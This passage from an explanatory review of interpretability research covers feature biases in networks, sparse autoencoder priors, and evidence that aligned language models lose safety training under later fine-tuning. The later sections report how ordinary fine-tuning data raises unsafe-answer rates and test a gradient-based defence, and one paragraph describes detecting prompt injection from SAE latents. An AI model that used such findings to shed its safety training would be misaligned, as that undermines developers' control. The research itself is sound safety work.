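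Networks can also code the same hard feature in different ways, which further distorts comparisons between them. Networks A and B both compute XOR, but the correlation between their activation distances is −0.79. Each has a correlation of −0.32 with a network that only copies X and Y, so each looks more like that network than like the other XOR network. In the 2025 examples, networks trained on several hard features were less similar to others trained on the same features than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. Lampinen and colleagues got much the same results when they measured the angle between activations instead of the distance.

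Neuroscientists use this kind of analysis to compare artificial networks with brains. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that easy features may help explain why very different networks match brain recordings about equally well. If the same few features dominate every network, the networks will look alike, whatever else they compute. This is a conjecture, since nobody has established that brains have the same biases.

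### Computing on encrypted numbers

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme case of how far a system's activity can differ from what it computes. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, and anyone with the key can then decrypt the result to get the correct answer.

A much simpler scheme, which handles only addition, shows the principle. Ann wants Bob to add 3 and 5 without learning either number. She adds a secret digit to each, 4 to the first and 7 to the second, and keeps only the last digits, which are 7 and 2. Bob adds these and returns 9. The secret digits add up to 11, whose last digit is 1, so Ann subtracts 1 from 9 and gets 8. If she chose the secret digits at random, Bob can't learn anything about 3 or 5 from the numbers he saw. Craig Gentry constructed the first fully homomorphic scheme in 2009. Such schemes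 can carry out any calculation made up of additions and multiplications.

Homomorphic encryption proves that a system can compute systematically with information that no simple tool can read from its internal activity, though it doesn't show that trained networks do this. It is also slow, and Lampinen and colleagues think that such practical drawbacks may push networks towards simpler codes.

Bob also differs from a network in two ways. A network that gives its answer unencrypted has to do any decrypting itself, so a researcher who has all its weights also has the key, although finding it could be very hard. And when the output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, a linear probe on that layer can recover any information in the output, so only earlier steps could stay hidden. In the parity experiment, anyone who looked for the hard feature could read it easily.

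### Two networks that draw the same skull

Variance and similarity summarise a network's activity. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, chose networks small enough to inspect all of their activity. Each network draws a single picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning a colour. A researcher can therefore draw any hidden unit's activity as a picture too, by colouring each pixel according to the unit's activation there.

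The first set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked as parents for the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm varied the networks' weights and gradually added units. One lineage produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rebuilt the network that drew it in regular layers, then gave a copy random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures look identical.

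The evolved and trained networks have very different hidden units. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, most units show irregular patches, and the two sides become symmetric only at the output. Changing one weight of the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing any weight of the trained one only distorted the picture.

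Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured if the network computes one regularity several times in separate pieces, and entangled if things that should vary independently change together. The opposite is a unified, factored representation. The function $|x|$ gives a small example of fracture. A network can compute it as $k\,(\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x))$ with $k = 1$, so that changing one weight changes the steepness of both sides equally. A fractured version computes $a\max(0,x) + b\max(0,-x)$ with $a = b = 1$. The outputs are the same, but changing $a$ alone makes one side steeper than the other.

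Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network is just as orderly as the evolved one when viewed along directions that combine several units. They looked at principal components and found that the disorder remained. That check is weak by itself, since the leading components can omit features with low variance. The team also moved all the weights at once in random directions, which doesn't depend on how anyone views the units. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, but the trained one did not.

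The comparison doesn't establish that gradient descent caused the difference, because the evolved network also had human selectors, a different history and a structure that grew as it evolved. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite earlier work in which evolution towards a fixed target picture, without human selectors, produced larger networks than the originals. This suggests that aiming directly at one target may matter more than the algorithm. Gradient descent can also do better. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to reconstruct the activations of a network that drew a butterfly, and rewarded the first network for making them easy to reconstruct. Its hidden units became visibly more regular. Depth and the number of connections may matter too, according to *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026).

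Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the difference affects what happens when a network is changed. They fine-tuned networks on only part of a picture, for example the region around the skull's mouth, first towards an open mouth and then back. After 30 rounds, the evolved networks had kept the rest of the picture largely intact, while the ones trained by gradient descent had damaged it. When the change was an X painted on one side of the skull, both kinds of network deteriorated badly. An orderly representation thus protected a network only against changes that fit its structure. Adding spare units to the evolved networks made them forget more, which supports the view that their organisation protected them.

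These three studies of the Picbreeder networks share two authors, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, and mostly concern a handful of pictures. The evidence about language models is much thinner. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate procedures for the two. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-4 may have unified the procedures or just learned each one better, and correct answers alone don't show which.

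### Whether interventions find what variance misses

Researchers can change a network's activations and watch its answers instead of relying on variance. Lampinen and colleagues did this with one of their parity networks. They took the difference between its typical activations with and without a feature, and added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This reversed the network's answer about either feature on every test input, without affecting its answers about the other unless the change was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change. Intervention therefore gave the right result about the hard feature, even though that feature explained little variance.

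But Lampinen and colleagues already knew what the hard feature was and used its labels to find the right direction. They argue that in practice researchers use the same tools that favour high-variance features to choose what to intervene on. A successful intervention can also hide a second mechanism, because if strongly changing one feature determines the answer, another feature that normally contributes will seem to do nothing.

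Their own experiments suggest that this is too pessimistic. When they kept only the first two principal components, the network's answers about parity fell to chance. From that result alone, a researcher could infer that something important lay outside those components, without knowing how the network coded it. But if a feature affects only rare inputs that nobody tests, removing it will seem harmless. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, which is simple for a network with two yes-or-no answers and very hard for a language model.

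Even a complete description of two networks' behaviour can miss a difference inside them. Kumar and colleagues could see every output of both skull networks, and the outputs matched. They found the difference by changing the weights, without having to guess beforehand which features to look for. They did have to judge whether each altered picture was still a sensible skull, which a person can do at a glance. Nobody can check all of a language model's outputs that way after changing one of its weights.

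## Sparse autoencoders and the assumptions of the reading tool

Researchers studying a language model can rarely name in advance all the features they should look for. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a popular tool for producing a list of candidates automatically. It is a small neural network trained on the language model's activations, so it has its own inductive bias, which affects which features researchers find.

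### How a sparse autoencoder works

The tool relies on the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents more concepts than a layer has units by giving each concept a direction in activation space and using only a few of those directions at a time. For example, the activation for a word in a French contract might be roughly the sum of a "French" direction and a "legal text" direction. An SAE is meant to identify the directions in that sum.

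Let $x$ be the activation for one token. The encoder turns it into a longer list of numbers $z$, called the code, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + c.$$

The entries of $z$ are called latents. Each latent's direction is a column of $D$, and the columns together form the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. The SAEs encoded the 2,304 numbers for each token as 73,728 latents, of which 80 to 320 were active at a time.

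The standard training objective is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. Suppose that only one latent is available and the activation has length 3 along its direction. If λ is 2, the objective is $(3-z)^2 + 2z$, which is lowest at $z = 2$. An activation of length 0.8 gives $z = 0$, because the improvement in reconstruction is not worth the penalty. The penalty therefore shrinks strong latents and switches weak ones off.

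Researchers usually find out what a latent stands for by collecting the passages where it is most active and asking a language model to describe what they have in common. Korznikov and colleagues note that early SAEs on small transformers had latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

### The prior in the penalty

The same objective follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that an activation is $Dz$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ (leaving out the constant $c$), and that before seeing it we expect each latent to have an exponential distribution with mean $m$, independently of the others. Then

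$$P(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\sum_i z_i}{m}\right).$$

The most probable code minimises the negative logarithm of this expression. Multiplying that negative logarithm by $2\sigma^2$ gives the SAE's objective, with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2/m$. In the one-latent example, λ is 2 if the noise variance and the mean are 1. Choosing a larger λ amounts to expecting noisier activations or weaker concepts. A real SAE only approximates the most probable code, because its encoder has to compute the code in a single step.

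The penalty therefore assumes that concepts are rarely strongly active and that they occur independently of one another. Suppose "French" and "legal text" are directions at right angles, each active with strength 1. Using a separate latent for each incurs a total penalty of 2λ. A single latent for "French legal text", pointing halfway between them, reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of about 1.41λ. If the two concepts often occur together, the objective favours adding the combined latent, even if the model represents the concepts separately.

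Other designs replace this penalty with a different constraint. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each token, which amounts to a prior probability of zero for any code with more than $k$ active latents. BatchTopK applies the same limit to the average over many tokens, and JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold it must exceed to be active.

### Independence over time

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, point out a further assumption. The objective for a text is the sum of the objectives for its tokens, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so the prior over the codes for $T$ tokens is

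$$P(z_1, \ldots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\left(-\lambda R(z_t)\right),$$

where $R$ is the penalty. This is the formula for independent draws from one distribution. It implies that concepts at one token say nothing about concepts at the next, and that the number of active concepts follows the same distribution at the start of a text as at the end. Under TopK that number is fixed at $k$.

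Suppose a latent for legal text is active on 1% of training tokens. After reading a page of a contract, a person would be almost certain that the next word also belongs to a legal text, but under the SAE's prior the odds against it are still 99 to 1. The latent can still stay active throughout the contract, because the model's activation at each token may contain strong evidence of the topic. But when the evidence at one token is weak, the SAE can't use the activations at earlier tokens to make up for it.

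Lubana and colleagues compared these assumptions with the activations of two language models processing ordinary text. The estimated number of dimensions the activations occupy at each position rose steadily along the text. In artificial data whose statistics did not change over time, that number stayed nearly constant. They also found that up to 80% of the variance of a token's activation lay within the space spanned by the activations of the previous 500 tokens.

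The 80% figure is an upper limit on what the context predicts, because the projection uses the current activation to choose the best combination of earlier ones. Some of the overlap also arises by chance, since 500 random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space would contain about 22% of the variance of an unrelated random vector. When Lubana and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct activations from their context alone, it explained 29% to 40% of the variance, still far more than it would explain if concepts were independent over time.

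### Days of the week on a circle

If a text involves more concepts than the number of latents an SAE can activate at once, the SAE cannot give each concept its own active latent. Lubana and colleagues prove that when this limit is no larger than the number of dimensions in which a smooth structure extends, an SAE with low error must break the structure up, so that some neighbouring points activate different sets of latents.

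Language models tend to arrange the days of the week in a circle. Put Monday at 0° and the other days at intervals of about 51°, and allow one active latent at a time. Seven latents, one pointing at each day, reconstruct all seven days perfectly. The circle is one-dimensional, so the budget is small enough for the theorem to apply. Compare this with an SAE that has four latents, pointing at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and may use two at once. The table gives the cosine of the angle between each pair, a measure of similarity that is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles:

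| Pair of days | In the activations | In the codes, one active latent | In the codes, two active latents of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Monday and Wednesday | −0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Monday and Thursday | −0.90 | 0 | 0 |

With one active latent, the codes don't reflect the order of the days, so someone who examined the latents would find seven separate concepts. With two active latents, Monday and Tuesday have similar codes, but the similarity between two codes can't be negative because latents are never negative.

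The SAE also represents positions between the days poorly. Two points at 25° and 27° are almost identical, but their codes share no latents because the border between Monday's latent and Tuesday's is at 25.7°. Near that border, the SAE loses about 19% of the activation's squared length. With 70 latents around the circle, it would lose at most 0.2%. A larger dictionary reduces the error by cutting the circle into smaller pieces. This is one cause of feature splitting, in which a broad concept breaks up into narrow latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature, which may split into latents for commas, periods and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general.

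Increasing the budget doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with different budgets on artificial data built from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. Small budgets broke the shapes into pieces. At about four active latents, a compact group of latents described each shape. Larger budgets spread each shape over many redundant latents.

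They found the same spreading in SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B with budgets of 64 to 256. Among the latents for years, for example, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Real SAEs therefore don't fail as cleanly as the one-latent circle, but single latents are still a poor guide to the shape. The shape also affects the model's behavior. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

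### A tool with a different prior about time

Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new. An attention layer builds the predictable code $z_p$ from earlier tokens, with the current token determining how much weight each one gets. An ordinary SAE then encodes what is left as the new code $z_n$. Training minimises

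$$\lVert x_t - D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}) \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_{n,t}).$$

The penalty applies only to the new part, so a topic that continues for a page is not penalized at every token. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the tool still assumes the new parts are independent over time.

After training on Gemma-2-2B's activations for a billion tokens, the tool explained 79% of the variance on web text, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. In 50 artificial stories, the predictable codes were similar for tokens within the same event and much less similar across events. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, the predictable codes related the subject to the verb in much the same way as in the unambiguous "The sailors man the boat", while the SAEs' codes changed sharply between the two. In chat transcripts, the predictable codes separated the user's words from the assistant's,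 although the tool had been trained only on activations from the model's earlier, non-chat version.

Some of this success follows from the design. The predictable code blends information from earlier tokens, so neighbouring tokens are likely to have similar codes whatever the text is about. A test on artificial word sequences is stronger evidence. Each sequence was a random walk between everyday words linked in an arbitrary network, which the model could infer only from the sequence. The predictable codes reproduced the network's layout. When the researchers replaced the activation for the last word with one derived from another word's predictable code, the model's next prediction changed as the network implied for four of the nine words. No other code passed this test for any word.

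People can't read the tool's predictable code one latent at a time, because it has no limit on the number of active entries. During training, the new part sometimes captured everything and the predictable part went unused. This was common with Llama until the team switched from TopK to BatchTopK. The predictable part also failed to dominate in a late layer of Llama, where Lubana and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs may have the right bias. Lubana works at Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, so tests by other groups are especially useful.

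Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, compared Temporal Feature Analysis with a simpler design of their own, in which each latent has a memory:

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,a_t.$$

Here $a_t$ is the latent's activity at the current token, $h_t$ is the value that the decoder uses, and λ is now the share of the previous value that the latent keeps. Training sets a separate λ for each latent. All the methods had 16,384 latents and the same number of training tokens:

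| Method | Variance explained, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Gemma-2-2B | Accuracy of latent descriptions, Gemma-2-2B | Trained weights, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 94% | 73% | 0.87 | 75.5 million |
| Temporal Feature Analysis (descriptions of the new part only) | 91% | 62% | 0.78 | 1.1 billion |
| Persistent SAE | 93% | 73% | 0.89 | 75.5 million |

Training for the same number of tokens may put the much larger model at a disadvantage, and Luo and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method. But the results suggest that an SAE can allow for time with a very small addition, which in the persistent version is only one number per latent.

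Their results also suggest that the independence assumption is only slightly wrong for most latents, since carrying over values from earlier tokens hardly improved reconstruction. In the small model Pythia-160M, the median learned λ was about 0.13, so less than 2% of a latent's value remained after two tokens. Even at the 95th percentile, λ was only 0.44. The latents whose values persisted longest were also the best at indicating the subject of a text, so the standard prior seems to do the most harm to concepts such as topic.

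### The shapes that each design can find

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each SAE design makes assumptions about how concepts are arranged in space, as well as about time. A ReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a boundary, where a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose a network represents small, medium and large objects as 1, 2 and 3 on a line. One ReLU latent can pick out the small objects and another the large ones, but any latent that is active for medium objects must also be active for small or large ones. JumpReLU has the same limitation. TopK allows more flexible regions because whether a latent is active depends on the values of the others, but it assumes that concepts differ in direction and all need the same number of latents.

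Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. They scored how well single latents matched a cluster, with 1 for a perfect match. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on a cluster that a straight boundary could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on one that it could not. In another test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, while the other designs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

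They then designed SpaDE, an SAE whose latents respond according to an input's distance from a learned point. A latent centred on 2 can pick out the medium objects. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster, and on activations from an image network its best latents matched the object classes more closely than those of the other designs. Hindupur and colleagues don't present it as the best SAE, because it makes its own assumptions and can produce latents that are too specialised. They also tested only concepts that exclude one another, so the results are a poor guide to concepts that can occur together, such as French and legal language in the same sentence.

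### Readable latents from random networks

If an SAE's bias influences what researchers find, they need to know what the tool produces when there is little to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights and up to 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model describe each latent, then tested whether the description was enough to tell where the latent was active. In many settings, the scores for random models were close to those for trained ones.

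A random network has learned nothing, but it still responds consistently to each word. A latent that is active only on "Tuesday" is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays. When Heap and colleagues removed this consistency by giving every occurrence of a token new random numbers, the scores fell nearly to chance. So a high score may reflect the text and the SAE more than what the model has learned.

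The latents differed between trained and random models. In trained models, they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models most still responded to only one or a few tokens. The scores also distinguished trained from random networks better in small models, and Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs found much more structure in trained networks. Heap and colleagues' results are evidence against the usual score, but they don't show that SAEs fail to find anything learned in training.

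Korznikov and colleagues instead used a trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary one. Its latents were almost as easy to describe (0.88 against 0.90), and editing facts through them worked just as well.

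Training could still move these directions much closer to concepts than random directions usually are. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given concept, but a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach about 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, variance explained fell to 58% and the score for editing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. In at least one setting, though, the best single latent still identified concepts such as a text's language or topic as well as the best one in an ordinary SAE. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

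### Using the tool despite its prior

Bhalla and colleagues argue that a wrong prior is not enough reason to reject SAEs, because if an SAE reconstructs activations well, its codes must still contain the activations' geometry, even if no single latent shows it. They grouped latents by which ones tended to activate together or exclude each other, and recovered structures for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. They also found a structure for uncertainty in scientific measurements, which they hadn't been looking for. They call this grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups unreliable. Several of them, including Lubana, also worked on *Priors in Time* and *Projecting Assumptions*, which criticise SAEs for their priors.

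A strong prior can help even when it is slightly wrong. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. The number varied by about 4 or 5 from case to case, yet TopK, which always used exactly 20, recovered 99.9% of the directions. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit, which leaves fewer ways to reconstruct the data with the wrong directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%. Most of the recovered directions were among the most common, since missing a rare one adds little to the reconstruction error.

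SAEs have also had mixed results in practice. Bhalla and colleagues cite their use in debugging deployed models and in finding candidate biomarkers inside a biological model. But in 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks and gave SAE research a lower priority. Korznikov and colleagues reported some of the most damaging results for SAEs, but they present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate the tool rather than a verdict on the tool itself.

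The evidence supports using SAEs to find concepts a model may represent, but not to rule any out. If changing a latent changes the model's answers in the expected way, that is evidence about the model, however the researcher found the latent. But if no latent for a concept turns up, the model may still represent the concept in a shape or for a duration that the SAE's prior makes hard to find.

When researchers know which information they need, they can build that knowledge into the prior. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in a test on artificial data, specifying which family of tasks an SAE should protect reduced the distortion of those tasks by about 25%, with no measurable loss in reconstruction.

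Luo and colleagues tried their persistent SAE on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. They ran a small model on records of agents at work and used a classifier to detect injections from the SAE's latents. The classifier was trained on activations from the end of the injected text and tested on activations up to 350 tokens later. The injection stayed detectable from the latents with long memories, and adding their combined direction to the small model's activations changed its judgement of whether to flag the record. All the attacks in the test had failed to make the agent do what the attacker wanted, so it's unclear whether the method would work as well on successful ones.

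## Fine-tuned language models that revert towards their pretraining

People who find a fault in a model, whether from its latents or from its answers, usually try to correct it by fine-tuning. Developers also fine-tune language models to align them, that is, to make them behave as intended, for example by refusing harmful requests. A little further training can often undo these changes, even when the new data are harmless. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that after fine-tuning they tend to return towards the distribution they learned in pretraining, much as a stretched spring returns to its resting length. On this view, pretraining acts as a prior that still influences the model after it has been corrected.

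### A language model as a compressor

Ji and colleagues start from the fact that a model that predicts text well can also compress it. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. The loss that pretraining minimises is the average of these lengths over a text, so the better a model has learned a dataset, the fewer bits the dataset takes to store.

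Their theorem concerns a model trained on three datasets together. $D_1$ is large and stands for pretraining, $D_2$ is small and stands for alignment, and $D_3$ is smaller still and stands for later fine-tuning. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ be the compression rates on the first two, normalised so that they are comparable. As $D_3$ grows,

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|},$$

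where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor", $k$ is very large and $l$ very small. In other words, later fine-tuning changes compression on each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens and aligns it on 10 million, so that $k$ is a million. If the constant factor is 1 and later fine-tuning changes compression of the pretraining data by a hundred-millionth of a bit per token, it changes compression of the alignment data by a hundredth of a bit per token. Each change totals 100,000 bits across its dataset. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, with dataset size corresponding to stiffness. The same force acts on both springs, and the stiffer one stretches less.

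The theorem is useful only for the ratio of the two changes, because the paper's definition of the normalised rate and its explanation are inconsistent about whether a higher value means better compression. The theorem also makes two strong assumptions: that the datasets are independent of one another, and that the probabilities of their texts follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. Ji and colleagues name the second as the main limitation of their theory.

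A more serious problem is that the theorem ignores the order of training. It assumes the model is fitted to all the data at once, so its predictions are an average of the datasets weighted by size. If the pretraining data were a million times larger than the alignment data, the alignment data would have about a millionth of the weight, and the model would hardly be aligned in the first place. Real developers train on the alignment data last, which changes the model's behaviour a great deal. The theorem suggests why a large dataset might dominate a small one, but it doesn't describe what happens when a model is trained on one after the other.

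### Resistance

Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into two effects. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution. Rebound is a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to that distribution when the training reverses. The more thoroughly the model was aligned, the faster it returns.

To test for resistance, they fine-tuned a pretrained model once through a dataset and saved a copy of its weights, or checkpoint, after each third. Each checkpoint then answered a set of held-out prompts. They trained the earlier checkpoints on the later ones' answers (forward) and the later checkpoints on the earlier ones' answers (backward), and compared the training losses. They used three models and three datasets: general instructions (Alpaca), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and safe replies to risky prompts (BeaverTails). These are the losses for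 the first and third checkpoints, with the backward loss first:

| Dataset | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.167, 0.235 | 0.184, 0.235 | 0.234, 0.259 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.201, 0.254 | 0.183, 0.243 | 0.239, 0.290 |
| BeaverTails | 0.285, 0.288 | 0.246, 0.261 | 0.228, 0.271 |

The other two pairs of checkpoints gave 27 comparisons, and the backward loss was lower in every one. The difference ranged from 0.1% to 30%, with a median of about 8%. The results have no error bars, but 27 out of 27 is unlikely to be chance.

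A lower loss on the way back doesn't necessarily mean that something pulls the model back, though. The loss depends both on how inherently unpredictable the text is and on how much the model differs from whatever wrote it, and the two directions use different texts. Suppose the early checkpoint's answers have an unavoidable loss of 0.17 per token, the late checkpoint's have 0.22, and the difference between the checkpoints adds 0.02 in each direction. The losses would then be 0.19 and 0.24, a gap like those in the table, even though neither model is harder to move than the other. Subtracting each checkpoint's loss on its own answers from the measured loss on those answers would separate the two causes.

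Another possibility is that fine-tuning hasn't moved the weights far. This could well explain why going back is easy at all, but it can't explain the asymmetry, because the distance between two checkpoints is the same in both directions.

### Rebound

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. In one task, the models continued film reviews and were scored on the share of continuations that a classifier judged positive. In the other, they replied to risky prompts and another model scored the replies for safety. Models trained on more positive examples scored higher before the negative training, but their scores then fell faster and ended lower. In each case, the score fell quickly at first and then levelled off.

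The effect grew with scale. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones fell faster at first and more slowly later, and a 72-billion-parameter model also showed the effect. The same pattern appeared with more pretraining, in checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small model, taken after 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens. It also appeared on film reviews when the negative training came first. These results fit the theorem, in which a larger $k$ means a larger imbalance. But a larger or better-trained model may learn faster from any data, including the negative examples.

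The one-equation model from the section on optimisers shows a more basic problem with the inference. Its weights were (1, 2), and training it to answer 3 for the input (1, 0) changed them to (3, 2). Training it to answer 1 again returns it to (1, 2) because the new data contain the old answer, although nothing in the model favours its old weights. Training it to answer −1 instead would take it past its starting point, to (−1, 2). Training on negative examples after positive ones reverses the data in the same way. A better test of an elastic pull would be whether the model goes back even when the later training data don't favour the old behaviour.

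### The first few tokens, and ordinary forgetting

Safety training may also be easy to undo because it changes so little. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues which found that alignment mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that has begun to refuse will usually go on refusing, so training can produce a refusal by changing only the opening.

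Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time. Its answers are safe 99% of the time after a refusal and only 10% of the time after any other opening, so about 98% are safe overall. If later training lowers the chance of a refusal opening to 50% and changes nothing else, only about 55% of answers will be safe. This explanation doesn't require any pull from the pretraining data or depend on how much of it there was. Pretraining still plays a role, because what the model does after other openings is largely what it learned then.

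Ordinary forgetting could also explain why a model loses its safety training. Training on new examples changes weights that old behaviour relied on, as when the small digit networks lost their accuracy on earlier pairs of digits. But forgetting alone doesn't explain why a model would move towards its pretrained state in particular, whereas elasticity does, so the direction of the change is more useful than its speed for telling the two explanations apart.

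### Choosing samples by gradient size

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured this direction, while looking for a way to fine-tune aligned models on harmless data without weakening their safeguards. They computed the gradient of the loss for each training example, whose size shows how strongly that example would change the weights. They then fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 of the 15,000 examples in Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, chosen in three ways. Afterwards they measured how often each model gave unsafe answers to 520 harmful requests, and how far its predictions diverged from those of the pretrained and aligned versions:

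| Model and examples used | Unsafe answers | Divergence from pretrained model | Divergence from aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, gradients nearest the median | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
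| Llama-3.1-8B, gradients nearest the median | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Before this fine-tuning, the models had given unsafe answers to 2.1% and 3.2% of the requests. The examples with the largest gradients did the most damage and also left the models closest to their pretrained versions. Elasticity predicts this pattern, which forgetting alone would not lead us to expect. However, the figures only compare the three selections with one another. To show that a model had moved back, we would also need to know how far the aligned model was from the pretrained one before this fine-tuning.

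Bach and colleagues also found that the examples with large gradients had short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the middle group and 201.7 for the group with the smallest gradients. Many were classification tasks or questions about a given passage. The aligned model tends to write at length, so it gives a terse answer low probability, which produces a large gradient. The damage may therefore come from learning a terse style, which also changes how answers begin, rather than from a stored tendency to revert towards pretraining. The directions of the gradients don't clearly favour either explanation. In the last layer, large gradients pointed slightly more towards the pretrained weights than medium ones did, but the differences were small and varied between models, and Bach and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

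Their remedy doesn't depend on the explanation. At each training step, it drops examples with unusually high or low loss and trains only on those whose gradients are nearest the median. They tested it on three models that learned four tasks in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The figures are the shares of harmful requests that got unsafe answers, averaged over the four stages:

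| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| O-LoRA, which learns each task in separate directions | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Gradients nearest the median | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

The median rule did little or no harm to task performance. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it scored 1.8 points higher on Qwen2.5, 0.1 lower on Llama and 3.9 higher on Qwen3. Choosing the smallest gradients was safer still but scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than the median rule. Capping the size of every update, a simpler measure, reduced unsafe answers on Qwen2.5 only from 36.7% to 31.2%, which suggests that the choice of training examples matters as well as the size of the updates.

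The selection added 51% to the computation. It slowed the loss of safety but did not stop it, and 18.3% is a high rate for a deployed model. The results varied widely between the four stages, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points for the median rule on Llama, so an average can hide a bad stage.

### Later tests on newer models

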